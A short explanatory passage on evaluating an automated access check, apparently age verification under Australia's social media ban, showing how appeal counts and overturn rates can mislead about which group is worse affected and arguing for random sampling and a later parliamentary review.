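Appeals are the easiest data to collect after launch, but they can make the wrong group look worse affected. Suppose half of the 1,800 people locked out in group A complain, but only one in ten of the 2,400 locked out in group B. The service receives 900 complaints from A and 240 from B, and concludes that A is worse affected, although more people in B were locked out. People are less likely to complain if they struggle with the language, can't use the form or expect nobody to listen, and these are often the people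 the check failed. To correct for this, the service can contact a random sample of people who started the check and never finished it.

If reviewers overturn 60% of the appealed decisions against group B and 30% of those against group A, the original decisions against B were probably wrong more often. The difference could also arise because people in B appeal only when their cases are very strong. The random sample would help to check this.

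A review date obliges someone to examine these figures, but the review has to take place after the figures exist. Australia's law calls for a review within two years of the ban's start, by December 2027. The eSafety Commissioner expects to publish its final evaluation in early 2028 and says some long-term effects may take five to ten years to emerge. The reviewers will have earlier surveys but probably not the complete results, and any group that has shrunk to a handful of children by then will still be missing from the data. Parliament could set a second review for 2030 and specify now which figures the government must provide, and for which groups.
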